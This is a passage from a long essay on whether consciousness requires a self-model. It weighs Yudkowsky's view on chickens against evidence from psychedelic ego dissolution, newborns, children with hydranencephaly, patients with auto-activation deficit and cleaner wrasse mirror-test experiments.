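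Peter Carruthers once drew the conclusion that Rosenthal avoided. His 1989 paper "Brute Experience" describes a driver who steers round an obstacle while thinking about something else and afterwards remembers nothing of it. Carruthers said that the driver's visual experience was not conscious, because it was not available to conscious thought, and argued that all animal experiences are like this, including pains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered his arguments strong enough to create a moral duty to eradicate or ignore sympathy for animals, even for dogs. The philosopher John Searle held instead that the everyday judgement that dogs have feelings outweighs philosophical arguments for doubting it.

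The driver is a weak example, because he may have seen the obstacle consciously and immediately forgotten it. Carruthers later abandoned the theory. In his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*, he explains human consciousness by a global workspace, a mechanism that makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. His view that there may be no fact of the matter about animal experience also dates from this later period. If he is right, both sides of the chicken dispute are mistaken, because it is neither true that chickens feel pain nor true that they feel nothing.

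### Jaynes and the "I" that chooses

The American psychologist Julian Jaynes went further than any of these writers in tying consciousness to a story about oneself. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), he described consciousness as something people learn to do with language. A person imagines a space, places a stand-in for herself in it, which Jaynes called the "analog 'I'", and tells a story in which this "I" tries out different actions. For example, a man wondering whether to leave his job imagines telling his manager and living through the following month before he decides.

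Jaynes thought this ability began roughly three thousand years ago. Before then, in his view, people facing a difficult decision hallucinated voices, took them for gods and obeyed. His evidence included the *Iliad*, whose heroes seldom deliberate and often act because a god tells them to.

Block objected in a review that Jaynes had confused consciousness with the concept of consciousness. People could be conscious without having that concept, just as their blood circulated before anyone had the idea of circulation. If the *Iliad* has no vocabulary for inner deliberation, that is much stronger evidence about how its poets thought about minds than about what their minds were like.

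Daniel Dennett replied on Jaynes's behalf that some things, such as baseball and money, cannot exist until people have the concept of them. This is a good defence of Jaynes's claim about the narrated "I", because a person may need to learn from others how to tell a story about herself. It does not work for toothache, which seems much more like the circulation of blood, which happened before anyone had a concept of it, than like money. Jaynes said that people can perceive, learn and even reason without consciousness in his sense, so his history does not imply that people in the Bronze Age felt nothing.

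One commenter on Jemist's essay defended a position close to Yudkowsky's, using a similar idea from Dennett. The commenter argued that human experience involves checking in on a story people constantly tell themselves, and that they need a culture to learn how to tell it. The commenter doubted that there is anything it is like to be an animal. Block's objection applies here too, since a culture could teach people to describe their pains without causing those pains.

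### Why self-modelling?

Human brains do many things that scientists only partly understand, such as predicting sensory input, combining sight and sound into a single scene, learning from reward and punishment, and modelling themselves. Jemist complained that Yudkowsky had picked self-modelling without explaining why the others could not be the source of experience. Jemist put the probability that he was right at about 15 per cent.

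Soares answered by comparing Yudkowsky to someone who opens the back of a watch and sees gears. She knows an arrangement of gears that would make the hands move as they do, and what she can see matches it. She can be confident that gears drive the watch, even if her neighbours suggest sunlight or spirits. Soares thinks Yudkowsky is in the same position, because he understands a mental process that would lead a system to talk about its experiences as people do.

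The story explains how Yudkowsky could be confident, but it gives nobody else a reason to be, because others cannot examine his unpublished list of requirements as the neighbours can examine the inside of the watch. A commenter found it hard to believe that he had a working theory that differed in important ways from existing ones and had judged it not worth writing up. Jemist suggested that he might be holding back details that could help someone build a conscious program. That would explain why he has not published the list, but it would not make premise 3 more likely.

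Rob Bensinger argues in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* that a monkey's screams tell other monkeys very little. The screams must roughly track whether it is hungry or hurt, or the others will stop helping, but its inner life can otherwise be disorganised. People use language to tell one another long stories about what they did, why they did it and what they will do next, and listeners catch inconsistencies. Bensinger thinks this put strong pressure on human brains to represent themselves as a single person with a consistent character. His best guess, held with low confidence, is that consciousness evolved in response to language.

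When Nell Watson asked whether this meant that children who grow up without language cannot feel pain, Bensinger replied that his argument is about how consciousness evolved, not how it develops in each child. Language may have caused consciousness to evolve even if people can be conscious without learning a language. His argument supports Yudkowsky's view of chickens but doesn't settle whether newborns are conscious.

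Sam Rosen objected that pigs in pain look and sound much like people in pain, have similar brain structures and need protection from injury just as much. He thought it would be odd if pigs had unconscious versions of thirst, lust and pain, and humans then became the first animals to feel them. Rosen also asked why, in that case, humans did not become conscious of their immune systems and growing bones. Bensinger could answer that people had more reason to talk about their pain than about their bones. But Bensinger's argument explains why humans developed a reflective self-model, and it supports Yudkowsky only if experience depends on having one, which is the point in dispute.

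Bensinger has a separate reason to think that suffering is rare. How much people suffer depends heavily on their expectations and on what they tell themselves about an injury, and hypnosis can reduce pain. This makes suffering look like a complicated product of higher thought, and evolution produces complicated things less often than simple ones. Bensinger calls these ideas "wild speculation". Their obvious weakness is that thoughts might raise or lower pain in humans without producing it. An animal without such thoughts could then still feel pain, and could have less control over it.

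### From reports to experience

Like Graziano, Soares starts from what people say about their experience. A commenter asked him whether this sets the bar too high, since no chicken will discuss the redness of red. Soares replied that a theorist who can build something that talks about consciousness for the same reasons people do has shown real understanding of consciousness. He added that this does not mean everything conscious must make similar claims.

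That concession is fair, but Yudkowsky's argument has the same gap as Graziano's, because explaining reports of pain doesn't show that a creature that makes no such reports feels no pain. The process that makes humans talk about pain might contain one part that hurts, a second that represents the hurt as one's own and a third that puts it into words. Chickens certainly lack the third part and may lack the second. Yudkowsky needs to show that nothing hurts without the second part.

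Premise 3 becomes much more plausible if illusionism is true and there is no separate part that hurts. But illusionists need not accept Yudkowsky's conclusion about animals. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated which beings deserve moral concern for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes illusionism in his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (2017) but still judges that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious.

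Another commenter suggested a milder reading of Yudkowsky's view, in which suffering requires reflection but pain does not. This does not fit what he wrote, which covered the pig's pleasure as well as its pain. According to Jemist, he later confirmed that he was talking about qualia.

### Does reflection come in degrees?

Under Premise 4, a creature either has a reflective self-model or lacks one. Several of Jemist's readers doubted this, and one collected evidence of simpler kinds of self-representation in animals. Dogs seem to understand when their own body is in the way, which suggests a bodily self-model. An experiment with pigs is closer to what Yudkowsky asks for. Researchers rewarded pigs with food for pressing one lever repeatedly when they were on a drug that causes anxiety, and for alternating between two levers when they were not. The pigs learned the rule and then applied it when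 something else made them anxious.

The pigs' behaviour depended on their own emotional state, so they were doing more than reacting to their surroundings. But as the reader who described the experiment pointed out, anxiety also has bodily symptoms, and the pigs may have been responding to a pounding heart and not to the unpleasant feeling. Even detecting the feeling would fall well short of thinking "I am anxious". A creature could have many such intermediate abilities, and nobody has said how many of them Yudkowsky requires. Soares mentions the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises itself, but only as a rough indicator of one item on Yudkowsky's list.

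A defender of premise 4 could say that consciousness results from a particular process, which a brain either runs or does not. One commenter answered that hearing also results from a particular process, yet some animals hear far better than others. Bensinger compares consciousness to a complicated machine, which may do something totally different or not work at all if large parts are missing. Muehlhauser assumes that the boundary of consciousness is fuzzy, like the boundary of life. If he is right, a chicken with a little self-representation might have a little experience, and the conclusion that chickens feel nothing would not follow. There may instead be a threshold, as Bensinger's comparison suggests, but someone would still have to show that chickens fall below it.

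### Feelings that nobody can report

Yudkowsky's argument would also fail if people have some experiences that they neither reflect on nor can report. Muehlhauser calls such possible experiences "hidden qualia". One of his test cases is an ankle injury that he does not notice right away. Most people would say the ankle did not hurt until he noticed it. Someone who believes in hidden qualia would say it may have hurt all along, but the part of him that notices and talks did not yet have the information.

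Block's overflow argument, which Muehlhauser covers in an appendix, relies on an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed a grid of twelve letters for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. When a tone just after the flash told them which row of four to report, they could name about three of its letters, whichever row it was. They must therefore have briefly held information about most of the grid. Block concludes that they experienced more letters than they could think about or report. His critics answer that people may have experienced only a blur of letters, and that the details became conscious when the tone directed their attention to a row.

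Muehlhauser also considers split-brain patients. Surgeons treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If a picture appears to the left of where the patient is looking, only the right half of the brain receives it. The patient says they saw nothing, because the left half usually controls speech, but their left hand picks out a matching object. The right half may have had an experience the patient could not put into words. This is poor evidence about chickens, though, because half a human brain might have a reflective self-model.

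The letters are a harder case for Yudkowsky because, if Block is right, people experience individual letters that they never represent themselves as seeing. Yudkowsky could reply that the experience still occurs in a brain with a reflective self-model, which a chicken lacks. He would then have to explain why experience requires a self-model if the model need not represent that experience. Bensinger is also open to hidden experience, and writes that he would not be shocked if some systems in his own brain were now suffering without his knowing.

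No experiment can directly settle whether hidden qualia exist, because any experience that a person reports is no longer hidden. Yudkowsky therefore cannot show that they do not exist, which makes his confidence about newborns hard to justify. Muehlhauser calls his own probabilities "made-up" and difficult to defend. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's theory Jemist's 15 per cent, or even 50 per cent, would still have to take seriously the possibility that a chicken with a broken leg is in pain.

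## People who lose the sense of self or the will to act

Some people report periods when they lost all sense of being someone, which researchers call "ego dissolution". If they were conscious during those periods, experience does not depend on a sense of self. Much of the evidence comes from 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic drug found in a toad's toxin and in many plants. Snorting it produces extremely strong effects that last only 10 to 20 minutes.

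### Six kinds of self-consciousness

In *The varieties of selflessness*, Millière (2020) distinguishes six things philosophers have meant by "self-consciousness". He argues that a person can lack any one of them and still be conscious.

| Kind of self-consciousness | What the person is aware of | A case where it seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Herself, in thought | Complete absorption in a task |
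| Spatial | Her location as her own | Sensory deprivation |
| Bodily ownership | Her body as her own | A delusion that one's arm belongs to someone else |
| Bodily agency | Her movements as her own | Total paralysis |
| Mental ownership | Her mental states as her own | Schizophrenia in which thoughts seem to be another person's |
| Mental agency | Her mental actions as her own | Thoughts that come unbidden |

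Someone who feels that her arm isn't hers may still know where she is, so one could argue that experience requires at least one of the six forms of self-consciousness. To refute this, Millière needs a conscious state that lacks all six at once, and he thinks 5-MeO-DMT can produce one.

Millière relies mainly on trip reports, the descriptions that drug users post on the website Erowid. One user "wasn't thinking at all, just simply experiencing", and so could not have been thinking about themselves. In an online survey of 515 users, 95 per cent reported losing their usual sense of space. Others could not feel their bodies at all, so they could not have felt that their bodies or movements were their own. Almost all describe being passive. Mental ownership is the hardest to assess, and for this he relies on statements such as "There was no self, nothing to separate me from the sensation." He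 calls the evidence preliminary.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked how anyone could remember an experience as part of their own life if it involved no self. Millière answers that people partly reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, and may add the "I" when they do. This is reasonable, but reconstruction could also remove a faint sense of self that was originally there.

### Terror with nobody there

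In *Being for no-one*, Letheby (2020) argues against the principle that people experience every conscious state as their own. Alexandre Billon and Uriah Kriegel had defended this principle against evidence from depersonalisation disorder, in which people feel detached from their own thoughts and actions. One patient said someone else "feels mechanically" in their place. Billon and Kriegel suggested that the states that patients disown might not be experiences. Patients might have access to these states, in Block's sense, and so be able to talk about them, without there being anything it is like to have them.

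Letheby argues that this defence fails for psychedelics, because users describe intense and memorable experiences and are healthy and sober when they describe them. His main example is the journalist Michael Pollan, who took 5-MeO-DMT and wrote that his "I" was blown to confetti. His terror continued after his "I" had gone, and he had the thought that this might be death, "though there was no longer a thinker to have it".

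A defender of the principle can still appeal to for-me-ness, the fact that an experience is given to someone. A woman with a headache feels it, while her doctor only sees her wince. Philosophers who believe in for-me-ness say this difference is part of what every experience is like, not an additional sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* explains that they think it is universal because, without it, a person's own mind would either not appear to her at all or appear just as other people's minds do.

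Letheby replies that if for-me-ness affects what an experience is like, Pollan's description is about as clear a counterexample as possible. If it does not, it amounts to the fact that the terror occurred in Pollan rather than someone else. Nobody denies that fact, but it does not show that Pollan was conscious of himself.

### An analysis of 411 trip reports

Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, use a larger collection of trip reports to defend for-me-ness. They point out that Millière quoted 19 reports on 5-MeO-DMT and Letheby two, and that neither explained how he chose them. Day and Zahavi took all 412 reports on the drug that Erowid had published by December 2024, excluded three that contained no first-person description, and added two from books, including Pollan's. Day removed the users' explanations and judgements, marked every passage about a change in consciousness,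 and sorted the losses of self into Millière's categories. Zahavi checked the sorting and agreed with all of it.

Of the 411 reports, 223 (54 per cent) describe ego dissolution. By comparison, Millière (2017), in *Looking for the Self*, analysed thousands of reports on seven drugs by computer and found it in about 7 per cent. Most losses were partial. About 16 per cent of the 411 reports describe losing track of place or time, 9 per cent losing ownership or control of the body, and 2 per cent losing ownership or control of thoughts. In 53 reports, the sense of self grew stronger or expanded, and one person described swimming "in an ocean of myself".

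The dispute centres on 69 reports, or 17 per cent, that describe extreme ego dissolution. Day and Zahavi conclude that these people kept a "radically minimal" self-consciousness, in which they had lost their names, their memories and any sense of their bodies or location, and only for-me-ness remained. They compare this to waking in a dark room, unable to move and with complete amnesia. A person in that state would not know who she was but would still be frightened.

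Day and Zahavi give several reasons for this interpretation. Users rarely say what they mean by "self" or "ego". Pollan does, but he means an "inner neurotic who insists on running the mental show", which is far more than for-me-ness. Many users also say they cannot properly describe, understand or even remember what happened. Some avoid the word "I", but perhaps only because they could not tell who they were. Finally, Day and Zahavi find it hard to see how anyone could feel terror or bliss unless the experience mattered to someone.

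The reports are vague, which is a good reason not to take "there was no me" literally, but it also makes them weak evidence that a minimal self remained. The number 69 doesn't settle the question, because both sides can accept it and interpret the same sentences differently. The argument from terror is weaker, because terror may require someone who is terrified, but she need not be aware of herself as that someone. Millière makes this distinction when he says that an experience can have a subject who isn't conscious of herself.

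Day and Zahavi also argue that, if their view of consciousness is right, every experience must have for-me-ness, whatever people report. No report of a psychedelic experience could then count against the claim that every experience has it. Letheby had warned that the claim might become unfalsifiable in this way.

The reports are also limited in practical ways: they are anonymous, 100 of them involve other drugs as well, and nobody could ask the writers what they meant. Timmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, interviewed people who had taken the drug in ceremonies and recorded their brain activity. They found a complete absence of self-experience, with awareness preserved, only in the most extreme cases. Like the reports, the interviews relied on memory.

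### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Day and Zahavi think much of the disagreement is about words. They point out that Millière accepted in a later article that every conscious state has for-me-ness, but he declines to call it self-consciousness because a person can be aware of her experience without being aware of herself. Day and Zahavi answer that philosophers have long used "self-consciousness" for this kind of awareness. The two sides could therefore agree about everything a drug user experienced and still disagree about whether to call it selfless.

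They disagree with Letheby about the facts, because he denies that Pollan's terror had any for-me-ness. They ask what this could mean, since the terror surely did not appear to Pollan as somebody else's. Letheby would say that the terror occurred in Pollan's brain, and that this is enough to explain why only Pollan could report it from experience, without any further felt feature. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle this, because both accounts predict the same reports.

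Trip reports also cover only what people felt. When a person loses the feeling of having a body, her brain may still model it to keep her breathing and upright. Her brain may also still have an attention schema, so these cases do not refute Graziano's theory. They do not refute Rosenthal's theory either, because the higher-order thoughts it describes are usually unconscious, as Millière acknowledges. They are a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's suggestion that he may be conscious only when he wonders whether he is. He could reply that the drug users created the experience later, when they looked back on it, but he would have to say this about some of the most intense experiences people describe.

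### Ego dissolution in a theory of self-models

In *Consciousness in active inference*, Deane (2021) accepts that ego dissolution challenges theories based on self-models and tries to explain it using such a theory. He starts from the idea that a brain constantly predicts its input. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. For example, an overheated animal moves into the shade, which returns it to the temperature its brain predicts.

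A brain choosing between actions must estimate how reliably each will bring about what the organism needs. Deane calls this estimate "subjective valuation" and thinks it underlies consciousness. People feel it as things going well or badly. In humans it covers many timescales at once. A gardener tipping a watering can expects water to come out now and the plant to grow over the following months.

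The sense of being an agent depends on a related process. The brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and turns down the resulting sensations, which is why people cannot tickle themselves. When it fails to predict a sensation, it attributes that sensation to an outside cause. According to the theory Deane uses, psychedelics weaken the brain's high-level expectations, so it fails to predict many more signals, including the results of the person's own thoughts. The brain then stops representing itself as the cause of anything, and the person feels that the self has gone. But the brain still estimates how well things are going, so the person feels bliss or terror. Deane concludes that ego dissolution is only partly selfless.

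Deane's theory explains why such strong emotions accompany the loss of self, but one of the descriptions he quotes fits it badly. A drug user perceived the surroundings, but the input "was not translated into needs, feelings, or acting". Deane takes this to mean that the person's preferences had less influence. The description could also be of an experience without any valuation, which his theory rules out.

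Deane thinks roundworms are unlikely to be conscious because they lack a model of control over longer timescales. But he explains ego dissolution as what happens when the higher levels of the human model no longer constrain the lower ones. If people still have experiences in that state, it is less clear why an animal that never had the higher levels should have none.

### Newborn babies

All of the drug users had normal adult self-models before and after the experience. Newborns have never had a reflective self-model, which is why Yudkowsky doubts that they feel anything. But they cannot report their experiences, so researchers have to rely on markers.

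*Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) reviews four kinds of evidence: how networks in the infant brain connect, how infants attend, how they combine the senses, and how their brains respond to "global oddballs". To produce a global oddball, researchers play the same short pattern of sounds many times and then change the pattern. For example, a baby might repeatedly hear four identical tones followed by a different one, and then hear five identical tones. The fifth tone is now the same as the one before it, so the brain has to keep track of the whole pattern to detect the change. Adults usually show the late brain response to such a change only when they are aware of the pattern.

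Bayne and colleagues conclude that consciousness is probably present in early infancy and may begin before birth. Supporters of a "late-onset" view think consciousness requires cognitive abilities that children are unlikely to have before their first birthday. Frohlich and Bayne (2024) more cautiously look for many markers that appear at around the same age, and conclude that infants are probably conscious by five months, if not earlier. They treat the capacity for self-awareness and introspection as a separate matter.

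According to Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness*, the 2023 review also suggests that babies are probably aware of fewer things at once than adults and take longer to grasp what is in front of them. But they easily process some things that adults find difficult, such as the sounds of foreign languages.

Evidence from the first days of life is more limited. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) reports that connections between the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and the cortex form at around week 25 of pregnancy. Many researchers consider these connections a foundation for consciousness, but they may form long before consciousness does. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* (2022) reports that newborns can tell their own cry from another baby's within a day of birth, and their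 mother's voice from a stranger's within about three days. It also says that whether newborns are aware is unknown, because doctors test awareness in adults by asking them to follow commands or describe their state, which newborns cannot do.

If newborns can tell their own cries and bodies from other things, they may already have a simple bodily self-model. They are therefore useful for testing whether experience requires reflection, but not for testing whether it requires any self-model. Even the evidence about reflection isn't decisive, because every marker of experience in babies relies on the assumption that it accompanies experience in them as it does in adults.

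Specialists mostly accept that assumption. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked people at two conferences about phenomenal consciousness in babies. Of the 247 respondents, 75 per cent said newborns are typically conscious and 9 per cent said they are not. Forty-nine per cent thought self-consciousness begins after six months, and another 22 per cent placed it between birth and six months. These figures imply that at least 114 respondents think newborns are conscious but not yet self-conscious. The survey did not define "self-consciousness", and most of these respondents probably did not have for-me-ness in mind.

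### Children born without most of the cortex

In 2007 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker described children with hydranencephaly. These children lose most of the cerebral cortex before birth, often because of a stroke, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have often assumed that such children are in a vegetative state, awake but aware of nothing. Merker spent a week with five of them and their families, and read more than 26,000 messages from an online group for caregivers.

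The children he met smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and fussed, cried or arched their backs when they were not. They responded differently to familiar people and to strangers, and had favourite toys, tunes and videos. Some acted on their own initiative as far as their disabilities allowed, for instance by kicking at hanging objects to make a noise or pressing switches that worked toys.

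Critics pointed out that many of these children keep some cortex, which might explain what they can do. Merker replied that the surviving cortex varies greatly from child to child and often does not match the child's abilities. Many hear better than they see, for example, although their remaining cortex is more often visual than auditory. He concluded that the upper brainstem, an older region beneath the cortex, can support experience by itself.

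Laughter and crying don't prove that someone feels anything, because some patients with brain damage laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad. A child's preference for one tune is harder to dismiss as a reflex, though the child might have learned it without any conscious experience. Parents may also see more in their child's behaviour than is there. Still, anyone who thinks these children feel something must give up the idea that experience requires a reflective self-model, since the children are very unlikely to have one. Deane notes that the neuropsychologist Mark Solms used cases like these to argue that feeling is the basic form of consciousness.

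Merker's account of experience still includes a kind of bodily self-model. He proposed that the upper brainstem combines information about the surroundings, the body's needs and its possible movements, all arranged around the body's position. Researchers later applied this account to insects. His cases also suggest that Graziano and Webb required too much for awareness in 2017, when they described fish as having only a precursor of it. Attention in fish depends on the optic tectum, and the children's brainstems contain the human version of that structure.

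### Patients who stop starting things

The narrow definition of consciousness concerns choices as well as the self, so people who lose the will to act are another test of it. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with what they later called auto-activation deficit. The patients had damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start and select actions. They could move and speak, and did well on intelligence tests, but they hardly ever began anything themselves. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to start mowing, but moved at once when his son told him to.

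The deficit affects thought as well as movement. When doctors ask these patients what they were thinking about during hours of inactivity, many say that their minds were blank. They are not usually sad or troubled about it. When someone asks them a question or gives them a task, they can reason, remember and carry out a plan.

In 2013 Smaranda Leu-Semenescu and colleagues woke thirteen such patients from REM sleep, when people dream most vividly. Four reported short, simple dreams. So at least some of these patients have experiences without being prompted, even though they rarely begin a line of thought when awake.

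Patients' reports of a blank mind are ambiguous. A patient could be seeing the room and feeling the chair while having no thoughts, or his experience itself could be reduced. Asking him does not settle this, because the question restarts the mental activity that was missing.

In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a stroke patient who had recovered from akinetic mutism, a condition in which people lie awake but hardly move or speak. She said that her mind had been "empty" and that she had had "nothing to say". She had apparently been able to follow the conversations around her but had felt no will to reply. If her memory was accurate, she had experiences for days while making almost no choices.

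None of these patients had completely lost the capacity for volition. The man with the lawnmower, for example, could pursue a goal once someone gave him one. Their cases are evidence that a person can be conscious without exercising their will, but not that a creature that never had a will could be conscious.

### A thick self or a thin one

Anyone who says that consciousness requires a self has to say how much of a self. Requiring a reflective self-model would exclude plants, fungi, single cells and probably most animals, but it would also appear to exclude newborns, Merker's patients and people at the height of a 5-MeO-DMT experience. A defender of this requirement can dispute each of these last three cases on different grounds, since the drug users may misremember and the children cannot tell anyone what they feel. But the defender then has to believe that the evidence of consciousness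 is misleading in all three cases, and needs a strong independent argument for the theory.

Suppose instead that the self is only for-me-ness. None of these cases then counts against the requirement, because if a newborn feels hunger, the hunger is given to the newborn. But the same is true of any organism that feels anything, so if a slime mould has an experience when it meets salt, it has all the self that the theory requires. A researcher would have to know whether the slime mould has experiences before knowing whether it has for-me-ness, and so can't use for-me-ness to rule out that it is conscious.

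A requirement between these extremes could still exclude some organisms without excluding newborns. Experience might depend on a bodily self-model, or on something like Deane's estimate of how well one's actions are working. The human cases do not refute either idea, because a brain can use such a model even when the person feels no self at all. They also offer little support, because living human brains rarely lack such models, so researchers have almost no cases that could show whether experience would continue without them.

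## Cleaner wrasse and the mirror test

An animal cannot describe itself, so researchers usually test whether it has a self-model by giving it a mirror. If it uses its reflection to find a mark on its own body, it must somehow have connected the reflection with that body. Until recently, only apes and a few other mammals and birds with large brains had done this in experiments. In 2019 a Japanese laboratory reported that the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish about as long as a finger, had done it too.

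### Gallup's chimpanzees

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first such experiment in 1970 and described it again in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He kept young wild-born chimpanzees alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called out and made threats, as if they had met a stranger. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies that they could not otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth, and they made faces in it.

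Gallup thought the chimpanzees had recognised themselves, but he worried that other scientists would find this too subjective, so he devised the mark test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted a red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell, and he had checked on his own skin that he could not feel it. Once the chimpanzees had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marked places with no mirror present. When he brought the mirror back, the number of touches rose more than 25-fold, and some chimpanzees looked at their fingers afterwards or sniffed them. When he marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror, they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee and ignored the dye.

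Three species of macaque failed the test after up to three weeks with a mirror, and a macaque in a later study failed after 2,400 hours. Gallup argued that an animal can work out who is in the mirror only if it already has a sense of its own identity, so the mirror reveals a self-concept the chimpanzee had all along. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito define self-awareness as the ability to become the object of one's own attention, and argue that an animal with this ability can also use its own experience to guess what others know, want or intend.

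When a chimpanzee touches the mark, that is good evidence that it connects the image in the mirror with a place on its own face. This requires a bodily self-model that includes what the body looks like. It does not obviously require thoughts about thoughts, which Gallup's larger conclusion depends on.

### A fish that scrapes its throat

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, eats parasites and mucus off the skin of larger fish. It has no hands to touch a mark with, but like many fish it scrapes itself against rocks to remove things from its skin. Masanori Kohda's laboratory in Osaka used this habit in an experiment with ten wild-caught wrasse, reported in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (Kohda, Hotta and colleagues, 2019).

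Seven of the ten wrasse attacked their reflections at first. The fighting stopped within a week, and in the meantime the fish behaved oddly in front of the mirror, such as by swimming upside down. Wrasse that saw another fish through glass never did this. The researchers think the fish may have been checking whether the reflection copied their movements.

They then injected small marks under the skin of eight fish, four of them on the throat, which a wrasse can see only in a mirror. They watched these four with no mark, with a transparent mark, with a brown mark and the mirror covered, and with a brown mark and the mirror uncovered. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all, and only in the last condition. The researchers did not count scraping by the fish with marks on their heads, because most of these had scraped their faces before they had a coloured mark.

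Kohda and colleagues concluded that the wrasse had passed the test but that this did not make it self-aware. They thought it perceived the reflection as its own body and nothing more. They added that scientists cannot accept a result as proof of self-awareness in one kind of animal and reject the same result in another.

Three fish is a small number, so the laboratory had students who had not worked on the first experiment repeat it. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues report in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022) that all 14 new fish scraped a brown mark when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Counting the earlier fish, 17 out of 18 had passed, compared with only about 40 per cent of the 97 chimpanzees tested by then.

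### Is it signalling to another fish?

The brown mark looks like a gnathiid, a tiny crustacean that is the wrasse's main food. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup says the species has a "hardwired preoccupation" with such blemishes. He suggests the wrasse takes its reflection for another fish and scrapes its own throat to tell that fish it has a parasite.

Kohda's laboratory had chosen a brown mark because it resembled a parasite, reasoning that a fish will not try to remove something that means nothing to it. In 2022 the researchers gave six wrasse blue, green and brown marks at different times. All six scraped the brown marks and none scraped the others. An experimenter who had used only blue marks would have concluded that wrasse cannot recognise themselves. But Gallup would expect the same result if the wrasse took the reflection for another fish, since a blue mark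 on another fish would not look like a parasite either.

Another experiment in 2022 distinguishes better between the two explanations. The researchers paired six wrasse that had already passed the test, marked every fish's throat brown, and put the two fish in each pair in adjacent tanks. Each fish could see its marked neighbour through the glass, and none scraped its own throat in two hours. If scraping were a signal to a fish with a parasite, some of them should have done it.

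### Can the fish feel the mark?

Gallup put his dye on the skin, but the wrasse researchers had to inject theirs. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that the injection probably hurts or itches. A transparent mark did not make the fish scrape, so the sensation alone does not explain the scraping, but the sensation combined with the sight of a mark might. Rhesus macaques, which fail the ordinary test, will use a mirror to groom around a surgical implant in their heads.

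To test how fish respond to an irritating mark, Kohda and colleagues injected six fish about three millimetres deep instead of less than one. These fish scraped their throats about as often without a mirror as with one. Fish with ordinary shallow marks never scraped without a mirror, so those marks probably do not itch. De Waal's suggestion is still possible, because a fish might notice a faint sensation only when it also sees a mark.

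A test with photographs removes the sensation. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, showed each of eight unmarked wrasse a photograph of itself with a brown mark added to the throat. Six scraped their throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of themselves or a marked photograph of a fish they knew, which is further evidence against Gallup's signalling explanation. The result needs repeating because one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six that passed scraped only once.

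### A remembered face and a remembered size

In the same paper, Kohda and colleagues report how ten wrasse responded to photographs before and after they passed the mirror test. Beforehand, they attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers about equally, roughly 25 times in five minutes. Afterwards, they attacked pictures of strangers 20 times on average and pictures of themselves 1.4 times. When the researchers combined faces and bodies from different fish, the wrasse attacked their own face on a stranger's body about twice, and a stranger's face on their own body 19 times. A photograph does not move, so the fish cannot have recognised it by seeing it copy them. The researchers conclude that a wrasse forms a mental image of its own face.

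Researchers tested whether the fish had merely got used to a particular face in the mirror. Wrasse tolerate a familiar neighbour but attack it if it leaves its territory and comes back, so the researchers showed eight fish photographs of a neighbour that seemed to have done this. The fish attacked the neighbour's picture about nine times, a stranger's about 17 times and their own 1.5 times. They evidently did not treat their own picture as that of an ordinary neighbour. But a reflection never invades a territory, so a fish might have learned to regard it as an unusually harmless neighbour.

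In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (2024), Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues tested whether wrasse also remember how big they are. Larger wrasse usually win fights. The researchers showed 15 fish photographs of strangers that were 10 per cent larger than them, the same size, or 10 per cent smaller. At first the fish threatened all three. Eight of them then spent a week with a mirror and seven did not. When shown new photographs, the seven behaved as before, but the eight threatened the larger and equal-sized strangers much less than the smaller ones. A partition stopped these eight from seeing the mirror and the photograph together, and they swam back and forth to the mirror most often when the stranger was larger, as if to check their own size.

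Kobayashi and colleagues call the wrasse the first nonhuman animal shown to have private self-awareness, meaning awareness of inner states such as goals, memories and mental images. The psychologist Alain Morin had already replied to the photograph study in *Self-awareness in fish?* (2023). He wrote that nobody had observed a mental image in a fish, and that some unknown mechanism might explain the results. Even if a fish did have a mental image of its own face, he argued, that would be one "tiny" aspect of private self-awareness and would not show that the fish has access to its emotions or thoughts. This second objection also applies to the later experiment, because a fish's face and length are facts about its body, even when the fish remembers them.

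### Has the fish been trained?

In 1981 behaviourists trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies in front of a mirror. Gallup and colleagues compare this to teaching someone the answers to an IQ test. Nobody rewarded the wrasse for scraping, but the fish usually had a week or more with a mirror before the test, and during that time they might have learned a useful response without recognising themselves.

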